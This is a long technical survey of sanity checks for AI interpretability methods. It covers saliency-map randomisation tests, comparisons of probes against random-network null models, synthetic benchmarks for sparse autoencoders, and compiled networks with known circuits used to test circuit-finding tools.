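The group randomised Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, in 17 stages. It ran both tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

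The group compared maps using three kinds of measure. Spearman rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map by value or absolute value, then correlates the ranks. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares average value, contrast and pattern in small patches. The third measure correlates histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarise the directions of the edges in each part of a map. Each measure equals 1 for identical maps. The group also did a null run of the measures, comparing gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and every average was within 0.002 of zero.

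The gradient and GradCAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because randomising the upper layers barely changed their maps. In one example, a network was trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with entirely random weights.

Some of the maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. People can mistake an outline of a bird for an explanation of the answer "bird", especially if they already expect the bird to matter.

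A very small network shows where the edges come from. It slides one filter of 3 × 3 weights across the image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is then

sum over the nine filter positions that cover the pixel of (1 if the ReLU there is active, otherwise 0) × (the filter weight on the pixel)

In an area of uniform brightness, the nine ReLUs are all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same value. Near an edge, only some are active, so the pixels there stand out even if the filter's weights are random.

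### Signed and unsigned maps

Some methods pass or fail depending on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the map's values. Suppose a map multiplies the gradient by each pixel's brightness, and the image is a handwritten digit in which 80% of the pixels are black (brightness 0) and the rest are white. Every black pixel gets a value of zero whatever the gradient is. If two networks have unrelated random gradients, the rank correlation between their maps is about 0.98 without signs, because the black pixels tie for the lowest rank in both. With signs, the correlation is about 0, because the black pixels rank in the middle, between negative and positive values that fall at random on the white pixels.

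Integrated gradients also multiplies by the image. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that the method failed the weight test when the comparison ignored signs, but that other researchers found it passes when signs are kept. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map, so maps look similar whatever the model's parameters. They add that conclusions about images do not transfer directly to text.

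The better comparison matches how people read the map. If they use one colour for evidence for a class and another for evidence against it, the signs matter. If they display only the strength of each pixel, the random network's map will also show the digit.

### When an untrained network highlights the right object

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the test images may be responsible for some of the failures. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight it, and a correct map for a random network may also do so. The two maps can then match without any fault in the method. Many ImageNet photographs have the same problem, since they show one centred object that is also the right answer. In causal inference terms, the task confounds the comparison because it determines both what the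 trained network learns and what the test images contain.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which a trained network should look at something that a random network has no reason to prefer:

- **Half-deleted digits.** They deleted half of the digit in about half of the images and trained a network to detect the deletion. On intact digits, the guided backpropagation map from this network clearly differed from that of a random network.
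- **Added shapes.** They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit image. They trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, both to 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted whichever object the network had to name.
- **Pairs of photographs.** They put two small ImageNet photographs side by side in random order, for instance an espresso and a baboon. The correct label always came from one group of five classes, which included espresso, and never from the other group, which included baboon. After training to about 77% accuracy, the network's map highlighted the espresso alone. Maps from a random network, and from one that had not been trained on this task, highlighted both photographs.

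Guided backpropagation passed all three. The added objects work as planted effects because the experimenter knows which part of the image determines the label, and can therefore judge whether a map is correct as well as how similar it is to another. But Yona and Greenfeld show example maps without similarity scores, so it is unclear how consistent the differences are across images.

### Noise gets the best score

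Binder and colleagues started from two tests that rank explanation methods differently. In one, they took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and blurred the 30 patches in each that a saliency map rated highest. If the map correctly identifies what mattered, the classifier's confidence in the class should drop quickly. Guided backpropagation did much better on this test than the gradient or integrated gradients, but it does worse than both on the other test, which randomises the model's weights. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also beat the gradient on the blurring test. LRP divides the class score among the units of each layer in proportion to their contributions, working down to the pixels.

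They trace part of the contradiction to noise. For a patch in maps A and B, the similarity index is

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ is the average value in the patch, σ² is the variance, σ_AB is the covariance between the maps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the covariance is zero, the second factor is close to zero, and so is the score. A program that ignored the network and drew fresh random noise for every map would therefore get the best possible result, much as software that ignores the data can pass simulation-based calibration. Gradient maps of deep ReLU networks are noisy themselves, so part of their low similarity may come from the noise.

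The contradiction also arises because the lower layers still work as trained when an experimenter randomises the upper ones. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, nothing above them can respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave that pixel blank both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised every layer of the image network VGG-16 above the twelfth. The LRP maps still showed the outline of a fish, and the surface of a lake and the grass stayed unimportant.

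Strong activations also tend to stay influential after randomisation. Suppose one group of units is five times as active as another group of the same size, and both receive random weights. If the more active group's total contribution is positive, the less active group's contribution exceeds it only about 6% of the time, compared with 25% if both groups were equally active. The regions that dominated the map before randomisation will therefore often dominate it afterwards.

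Some networks barely change when a single layer is randomised. ResNet-34, for example, has skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one of its late layers, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The LRP maps also stayed nearly the same, as they should have, because the network was still computing much the same thing.

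They conclude that researchers should use the test to check whether randomisation affects a map at all, and shouldn't use the similarity scores to rank methods. The arguments about noise and intact layers support this well. The blurring test is weaker evidence that guided backpropagation is better than the gradient. Blurring a patch removes its edges, so a map of edges might do well whatever network it came from. Running an edge detector through the same test would show how much of the result could be due to edges alone.

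*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two repairs to the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise on the result. Efficient MPRT drops the similarity scores and measures how much more complex a map becomes after the whole network is randomised. A program that produced pure noise should fail this version, because its maps would be equally complex before and after randomisation. Neither repair removes the confounding that Yona and Greenfeld describe, since the images are still the same.

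### Which conclusions survive

On ordinary pictures with one main object, guided backpropagation can produce nearly the same map for a trained and an untrained network. Neither group of critics disputes this. Such a map can't show a viewer what, if anything, the network has learned, regardless of whether the method or the picture is at fault.

Guided backpropagation's maps followed the planted objects, which contradicts the broader claim that the method is independent of the model. Random noise would have even lower similarity scores than the gradient, so the gradient's low scores are not evidence that it is the better method.

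Passing the test is therefore less informative than failing it, because a pass shows that the map depends on the weights in some way, but not that the highlighted pixels influenced the decision. Before relying on a saliency method, a researcher could run the weight test on their own network and images, then plant an object that determines the label and check whether the map highlights it.

### Maps that still barely change

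Researchers were still running the weight test in 2026, and some new methods failed it. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, split a trained ReLU network into two parts with no negative weights, whose difference equals the original output. They then adapted existing saliency methods to the split network, including a gradient method (SplitGrad) and a version of LRP (SplitLRP). For the test, they randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared the saliency maps before and after. The table includes one version each of SplitGrad and SplitLRP, along with three older methods, including deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation that blocks negative signals but ignores which units were active.

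| Method | HOG | Rank correlation, with signs | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Deconvolution | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| SplitGrad | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| SplitLRP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

Randomising the last three layers left SplitLRP's ranking of the pixels almost unchanged. The map is meant to explain the score for a class such as "dragonfly", but after the randomisation that score was no longer related to dragonflies. Zimmermann and Loho report this failure and attribute it to the non-negative weights, which make the signal grow so much on its way down that changes in the last layers hardly matter.

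SSIM alone would have hidden the problem, because it gives SplitLRP a lower similarity than integrated gradients. A change of scale may be the reason. If the second map has the same pattern as the first but is 2.5 times as strong, both factors in the formula are about 0.69 and the SSIM is about 0.48. Rank correlation ignores scale, so it would be 1.

The choice of measure also affects the claims for the other new methods. Zimmermann and Loho write that their gradient-based variants changed more than every older method they tested, but their figures support this only for SSIM. On rank correlation, SplitGrad changed much less than integrated gradients (0.71 against 0.10), and on HOG every new variant changed less than the plain gradient.

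A method that fails the weight test can still locate objects well. In one version of SplitLRP, the strongest pixel lay inside the object in 87% of test images, compared with 61–68% for ordinary LRP, yet that version's rank correlation after randomisation was 0.999. Tests that reward a map for landing on the object have the weakness that Yona and Greenfeld identified, because an untrained network's map may also highlight the object.

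*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports similar failures when the whole network is randomised. On a vision transformer, maps from one form of LRP still had an unsigned rank correlation of 0.45 with the original maps, the highest of all the methods tested. On VGG-16, the correlation for another form was 0.34.

The paper also compares the calculations behind the maps. It treats the backward pass as a game in which two players choose routes from the class score down to the pixels, which gives every route a probability. The difference between a trained and a randomised network is then a Hellinger distance:

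distance = √(1 − Σ √(p × q))

Here p and q are the probabilities of the same route in the two networks, and the sum runs over all routes. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the networks share no routes. Suppose two routes lead to the same pixel, with probabilities of 90% and 10% in one network and 10% and 90% in the other. The distance is √(1 − 0.6), or about 0.63, but the pixel receives the same total in both maps.

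In the experiments, the distance jumped as soon as the first layer was randomised, then levelled off near its value for a fully random network, even where the maps stayed similar. The information is therefore lost in the last step, which adds up the routes at each pixel. As *Playing the Network Backward* acknowledges, this doesn't fix the maps, which are what people look at.

### The dead salmon

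*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes as its model a 2009 null run in neuroscience. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures a signal related to brain activity in thousands of small cubes called voxels, and the analysis tests each voxel for a link with what the subject was seeing. The standard methods of the time found voxels in the salmon that apparently responded to the photographs.

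The error was not correcting for multiple comparisons. If a scan has 10,000 voxels that contain only noise, a test with a 5% false positive rate will flag about 500 of them, and a stricter test with a rate of 0.1% will still flag about 10. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/10,000 = 0.000005, to keep the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of flagged voxels that are false positives. Because a dead fish has no brain activity, every voxel flagged in its scan is clearly a false positive.

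The salmon went through the scanner as well as the software, so it tested the pipeline from the beginning. It did not expose every problem in the field; later studies found that common statistical procedures in fMRI software inflated the false positive rate, and that different research groups got different results from the same data.

### Random networks as null models

The AI counterpart of the salmon is a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a small demonstration in which researchers randomised the weights of BERT, a language model. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, summarised its activations at each layer and looked for correlations between these summaries and whether the review was positive. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, several correlations were significant. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations,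 also predicted the sentiment with some success.

A correction would probably remove the correlations, which were weak, but the probe is a harder case. A random network still receives the words of the review, and its layers mix them without erasing them, so a probe can learn that "dreadful" tends to go with a negative review. Probes usually have to beat random guessing, and this one could do so even though the network has learned nothing.

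The remedy is to compare the trained network with many random ones. The experimenter runs the same analysis on B random copies and computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network)/(B + 1)

The paper tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 random copies in each. For sentiment, it used 1,000 sentences and an ordinary trained BERT. Every layer did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did better than the random copies, and by a much smaller margin than they beat guessing. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might have confirmed it.

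The third task tests whether a language model represents where places are. A probe predicts latitude and longitude from the activations that Pythia-160m, a small model, produces for place names. This time the random copies kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word before any layer processes it. The embeddings explained about 45% of the variation in location on their own, and about 38% after passing through random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and clearly better by the end of the network, so the model learned some geography there. But someone who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited the trained layers with all the location information already in the embeddings.

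As with the shuffled personas in the bias audit, the choice of null decides which question the test answers.

| Null model | What it keeps | What beating it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The network's design and the input text | Training added something |
| Layers random, embeddings trained | Whatever the embeddings contain | The layers above the embeddings added something |
| Labels shuffled | The trained network | The probe found a real association, which may come from the text alone |
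| A partly trained version | What the network learned early | Later training added something |

Comparisons with random copies also need correction for multiple tests, as in the salmon study. With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.0099. An experimenter who tests all 12 layers of BERT and applies the Bonferroni correction needs a p of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, for any one layer. That requires at least 239 random copies.

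In the refusal experiment, suppose a researcher claims that a model represents its decision to refuse before it writes a word. The model refuses 20% of the prompts, so always predicting that it will answer is right 80% of the time. A probe on the model's activations is right 90% of the time. If the same probe reaches 87% on randomly initialised copies of the model, seven of the ten points above the 80% baseline come from the wording of the prompts, and training accounts for at most three.

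Other tools also produce plausible results on random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites examples involving sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a small number of active features, and circuit searches, which look for the parts of a network that supposedly carry out a task.

More than one explanation can beat every random network. The paper's example is a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A researcher who switches off B finds that A alone reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, and might report A as the mechanism. Another could switch off A and report B. To tell the two explanations apart, they have to intervene on the network, for example by setting B to 1 while the input is 0. The network then outputs 1, while the explanation based on A alone predicts 0.

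## Known features and circuits as tests of interpretability tools

A comparison with random networks can show that a tool reports structure that training did not create. To test whether the tool also recovers existing structure, researchers need activations or whole networks that they built themselves, so they know what those contain.

### Sparse autoencoders

At each layer, a language model represents a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A feature is a direction in the space of those numbers that stands for one concept, such as "this text is in French". Many researchers think a model fits in more features than there are numbers in the list by letting the directions overlap a little. This works if only a few features are active at a time, but it means that single numbers don't correspond to concepts.

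A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the mixing. Its encoder converts the activations x into a longer list of values, called latents, most of which are zero. Its decoder has one direction d for each latent, and rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the active latents:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂ while keeping the number of active latents small. Researchers hope that the learned directions are the model's own features. They cannot check this directly in a real model, because nobody has a list of its features, so they rely on indirect scores. The simplest is explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the activations.

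### Building activations with a known answer

With synthetic activations, the experimenter writes the list of features first:

1. Choose a set of directions at random. These are the true features.
2. For each sample, decide at random which features are active and how strongly.
3. Multiply each active direction by its strength and add up the results.
4. Train an SAE on the sums alone, then compare its decoder directions with the true ones.

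The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. One method finds the most similar latent for each true feature. A stricter method pairs latents and features one to one, choosing the pairs with the highest total similarity, and reports the average. Random directions score above zero on both methods. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given feature has a similarity of about 0.35.

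A two-dimensional example shows why explained variance can't replace this comparison. Suppose a model has two features. The direction (1, 0) means that a request is harmful, and (0, 1) means that it concerns weapons. Every request about weapons in the data is also harmful. An SAE learns the directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), with this encoder:

z₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

z₂ = 1.41 × max(0, x₂)

| Request | Activations | z₁ | z₂ | Reconstruction |
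|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, not about weapons | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| About weapons | (1, 1) | 0 | 1.41 | (1, 1) |

The explained variance is 100%, but the second direction has a similarity of only 0.71 with the weapons feature. The first direction is exactly right, but its latent is inactive for every request about weapons, so someone who labelled it "harmful" and used it to flag requests would miss all of those. The test must therefore also compare when the latents are active with when the features are.

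Training favours the wrong directions because they get a lower sparsity penalty. A request about weapons activates two latents with a total strength of 2 under the true features, but only one latent with a strength of 1.41 under the wrong directions. Researchers call this error feature absorption.

### Good reconstruction, few features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each sample. They gave every sparse autoencoder 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, to match the data. They tried four designs, which differ mainly in how they keep the latents sparse. TopK keeps the 20 largest latents for each sample, BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 per sample across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka also requires the first part of its list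 of latents to give a rough reconstruction by itself.

When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. Its success is a positive control because it shows the data contained enough information to find them.

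In the more realistic version, the most common features were active in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

The uneven frequencies account for much of the gap between 71% and 8%. With these settings, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of activity, and the most common 43% produce nearly 99%. Most of the features that TopK missed were active in fewer than one sample in a thousand. Missing them hardly affects reconstruction, but it would matter to someone looking for signs of deception, which may be just as rare.

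### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations, from layer 12 of Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B. Without a list of true features, they built SAEs that could learn only partly, and looked at whether the usual scores revealed the handicap. Each SAE had 73,728 latents. There were three kinds of handicap:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
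- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move, but it must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- **Frozen encoder.** The random weights that determine what each latent responds to never change. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

Besides explained variance, the table shows two other common scores. Sparse probing measures how well the single best latent predicts a concept, such as the language of a text, where guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing swaps latents between words to change one fact and leave others alone. For example, the edit should make the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people in Paris speak French. The figures are averages over three training runs of BatchTopK with 160 active latents.

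| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A fourth score measures interpretability automatically. One language model describes the texts that activate a latent, and another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88.

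Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their result when they conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. No single baseline matches them on every score, because the frozen decoder is the best baseline for sparse probing and the soft-frozen decoder is the best for causal editing. Across three layers in two models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

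The soft-frozen decoder also has enough freedom to learn a great deal about the features. A direction that must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, a random starting point is almost at right angles to any given feature, and even the closest of 73,728 random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.09. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity from 0.6 to about 0.31, but it lowered causal editing only to 0.68 and sparse probing to 0.64.

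If an SAE with a random decoder scores 0.69 and a trained one scores 0.72, a score of 0.72 is poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each score. They present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) had earlier randomised the model instead of the SAE in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. SAEs trained on the activations of random transformers (the type of network behind language models) had latents about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. A later version of the paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits the claim to "many settings". A commenter in the forum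 thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports, second-hand, that other interpretability researchers accepted the result but thought the automated scoring partly explained it. The commenter was also not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than the model. The sentiment probe on the random BERT also learned features of the data rather than the model.

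### SynthSAEBench

Real concepts are rarely independent, so a test with independent features may leave out what makes the task hard. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 features are active in each sample. Its SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because a real model probably has more features than any SAE has latents.

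To make features occur together, the generator draws correlated normal random numbers for each sample, one per feature, and activates a feature if its number is above a threshold. The threshold determines how common the feature is, so a threshold of 1.64 makes it active 5% of the time. The generator also arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and only one of a parent's children can be active at a time. For example, a "golden retriever" feature could be active only when "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" could not be active together.

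Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score the timing of each latent as well as its direction. They use F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose half of the harmful requests in the weapons example concern weapons. The latent with the perfect "harmful" direction then has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is only 0.67.

The best SAE design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Ordinary classifiers trained with the true labels reached 0.97, so the activations contained the missing information. The Matching Pursuit SAE, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next, had the highest explained variance but recovered features poorly. When the same features had to share fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose and its feature recovery fell. It was using accidental overlaps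 between directions to reconstruct the activations.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the benchmark as a lower bound. Its features are exact linear directions, as SAEs assume, so a violation of that assumption can't explain why an SAE design fails, and a design that fails here is very unlikely to work on real activations. Success is much weaker evidence, because real models may contain structure that no one has thought to include in the benchmark.

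This argument requires the synthetic task to be easier than the real one in the ways that matter, which is hard to guarantee. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how many features a real model has or how strongly those features correlate. In their benchmark, the similarity between a typical feature and its closest neighbour is about 0.15, which they estimate is what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, which has 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, the similarity is about 0.36. Because the features are more crowded there, failing that test is weaker evidence against a design.

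Results also depend on the training settings. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench with their own settings, and Matryoshka came last, with an average similarity of 0.31 at 20 active latents, compared with 0.64 for TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had ranked Matryoshka first among their five designs, which did not include plain TopK. Matryoshka SAEs also tend to have latents that never activate when the target number of active latents is low, which may explain part of the disagreement. A design that does poorly on synthetic data might therefore do better with other settings.

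### A perfect SAE that scores badly

Known-answer data can also validate benchmark scores, since a benchmark is itself a pipeline. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) recreated three tests from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs of language models, on SynthSAEBench data. He ran them on 35 trained SAEs and a perfect oracle, an SAE whose decoder directions are the 4,096 most common true features and whose latents are active exactly when those features are. A good score should rank the oracle first and rank the other SAEs by how well they recover the features.

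Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) did not reliably give better SAEs higher scores. This test trains a classifier on data in which two concepts always occur together, for instance data in which every doctor is male. It then switches off the latents most closely linked to the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears. With the usual 10 latents switched off, the oracle scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 switched off, the rank correlation between the score and the average matched similarity was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse.

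Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents linked to one of several related concepts, such as a profession, and measures whether this degrades a classifier for that concept more than classifiers for the others. At its usual setting, the score correlated at −0.03 with matched similarity. As a negative control, Chanin repeated the test with rarer features that the SAEs were too small to represent. The score should then be unrelated to quality, but the correlation was +0.42.

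Sparse probing did better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on the ordinary tasks and between −0.41 and 0.23 on the negative controls. Its weakness is that scores saturate easily. With 16 latents per classifier, almost every trained SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, although their average matched similarities ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin also damaged a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B in two ways. He shuffled its decoder, giving every latent another latent's direction, and he replaced its weights with random ones while keeping the number of active latents about the same.

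| Test | Intact SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (5 latents) | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder ruins the reconstruction but doesn't affect sparse probing or automated interpretability, because neither test uses the decoder. SCR detects the shuffle easily, but it ranks the oracle below many imperfect SAEs. Validating a test therefore requires both damaged controls and a perfect one. Causal editing detected both kinds of damage, but it requires a language model with factual knowledge, so synthetic activations can't supply an oracle for it.

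The shuffled decoder also helps to interpret the frozen baselines. Sparse probing and automated interpretability use only the encoder, so an SAE with a frozen decoder can do well on them because its encoder is still trained. The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for these tests. It scored 0.64 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE, and only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Training therefore makes more difference on these two tests than the comparison with frozen decoders suggests.

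Small gaps between scores may also be noise. Chanin scored one SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for a single run of each to show a reliable difference. For sparse probing with one latent, the minimum was 0.035, which is larger than the 0.03 gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder. He also trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. On several tests, including versions of SCR, TPP and sparse probing, a different variant scored best in each round of training.

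### Compiling a program into a network

A circuit is the set of parts in a network, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular task. Researchers worked out the reference circuits for trained language models by hand and may have missed something. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns a program into a network's weights, so researchers know that network's circuit exactly.

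The programming language has operations that correspond to the two main parts of a transformer. Attention heads move information between positions in a text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately. For example, a program can compute, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". It marks each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, then averages the marks up to that position. For the input "x a x x", the marks are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4.

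Tracr reserves separate activation dimensions for each variable in the program. It sets the weights of an MLP to compute the marks. It then sets the weights of an attention head in the next layer to attend equally to every position up to the current one, which averages the marks. If an interpretability tool reports that some other part does the averaging, the tool is wrong.

Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones. Most are zero, and the variables don't overlap, so a tool might succeed on them and fail on a trained network. InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues published in 2024, therefore uses networks trained to follow a known computation. The training swaps activations between runs on different inputs. Suppose the program runs on "x a x x" but receives the marks from "a a a x", which are 0, 0, 0, 1. Its last output changes from 3/4 to 1/4. The training makes the same swap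 in the network by copying the activations of the part that should hold the marks from the "a a a x" run into the "x a x x" run, and penalises the network unless its last output is also 1/4. It also swaps activations in parts that should play no role, and penalises any change in the output.

### Ranking circuits by faithfulness

Researchers score a proposed circuit by replacing every signal from outside it and measuring how close the network's outputs stay to those of the intact network. They call this closeness faithfulness. The replacements can be activations from another prompt (resampling), averages over many prompts, or zeros.

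In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the better of two circuits of the same size has higher faithfulness. They used ten InterpBench networks and four tasks, such as predicting which name comes next in a sentence, for which other researchers had published circuits in trained language models. They made altered versions of each reference circuit by swapping some of its parts for others. They defined the better circuit as the one that gave the right answer more often on new prompts when the signals outside it were resampled. For 13 of the 14 tasks, the right answer was the intact network's output, even when that output was wrong. They counted a misranking whenever the worse circuit had higher faithfulness.

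With resampling, faithfulness misranked 4.4–7.8% of pairs of altered circuits in the language-model tasks and 0.7–16.3% in the InterpBench networks. With zeros instead of resampling, the rate reached 70% in two of the InterpBench networks. In one of these two, faithfulness with zeros also misranked 72% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one, and the higher-scoring circuit was on average 61 percentage points less accurate. Among circuits found by four automated search methods, faithfulness with resampling misranked 13.2–24.4% of pairs in the language-model tasks.

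Many of the misrankings under resampling involved small differences. The test used 100 prompts with three sets of replacements each, so in a task with one answer per prompt, a single changed answer shifts the result by a third of a point. In the language-model tasks, the median loss from choosing the wrong altered circuit was one point, and only 333 of 2,879 misrankings lost five points or more. For the circuits from automated searches, the average loss was one or two points. Another set of prompts might well reverse some of these misrankings. With zeros, 10,607 of 16,234 misrankings lost at least five points, which is good evidence against using zeros to choose between circuits.

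Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to the replacements, which give the remaining parts of the network inputs they would not normally receive. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and, for each, tried restoring up to 50 random selections of the intact network's signals outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. Because they tried so many selections, it would help to know how often the same search overturns a correct ranking. The smaller restorations are more persuasive, since restoring only about 5% of the groups of signals was enough in 60 pairs.

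### Several circuits with the same behaviour

Even a perfect ranking by behaviour would not identify the mechanism, because larger networks can have the same ambiguity as the one with units A and B. EAP-IG, one of the automated methods, found circuits of the same size as the known one in each of the ten InterpBench networks. In every network, these circuits on average gave the intact network's answer at least as often as the known circuit did. In one network, 30 different circuits averaged 100% agreement with the intact network, although the designers had trained it to follow a single computation.

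Some of this variety may come from unimportant connections. To run the known circuits in their software, Geng and colleagues had to keep every outgoing connection of every part, which expanded one circuit from 30 connections to 587. Two circuits of that size could share all the important connections and differ only in the others.

When researchers know the circuit, they can compare its connections with those a tool reports and calculate the tool's recall and precision. The known circuits are imperfect, though. In the ten InterpBench networks, they reproduce between 97.3% and 100% of the answers, so a little of the computation may happen outside them. The published circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions reproduces only 34%, so a tool that disagrees with it may be right.

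### More realistic data

Synthetic activations and compiled programs specify what is inside the network. In *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson (2026) instead plant structure in the training data and let a network learn from it. Percolation theory describes the clusters formed by randomly filling sites on a grid. At a critical density, just before one cluster spans the whole grid, the grid has many small clusters and a few very large ones, which consist of smaller clusters with the same statistical properties. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson argue that natural data have a similar structure, since broad concepts contain narrower ones at every scale.

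To build a dataset, they start with separate points and join neighbouring clusters in random order. Each merger creates a hidden variable with a random value, which all the points in the new cluster share. The network has to predict the sum of a point's hidden values, divided by the square root of how many there are. For a point with the values 0.5, −1.2 and 1.0, the target is 0.3/√3, or about 0.17. Percolation theory fixes the sizes and shapes of the clusters, so the experimenter has fewer settings to guess than in SynthSAEBench.

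A small network trained on one cluster of 200,000 points explained 94% of the variation in the targets, compared with 51% for a linear model. Linear probes also predicted the hidden variables more accurately from the network's activations than from the raw inputs. A network with random weights would be a stricter baseline than the raw inputs, because random units alone can make some nonlinear quantities easier for a linear probe to predict.

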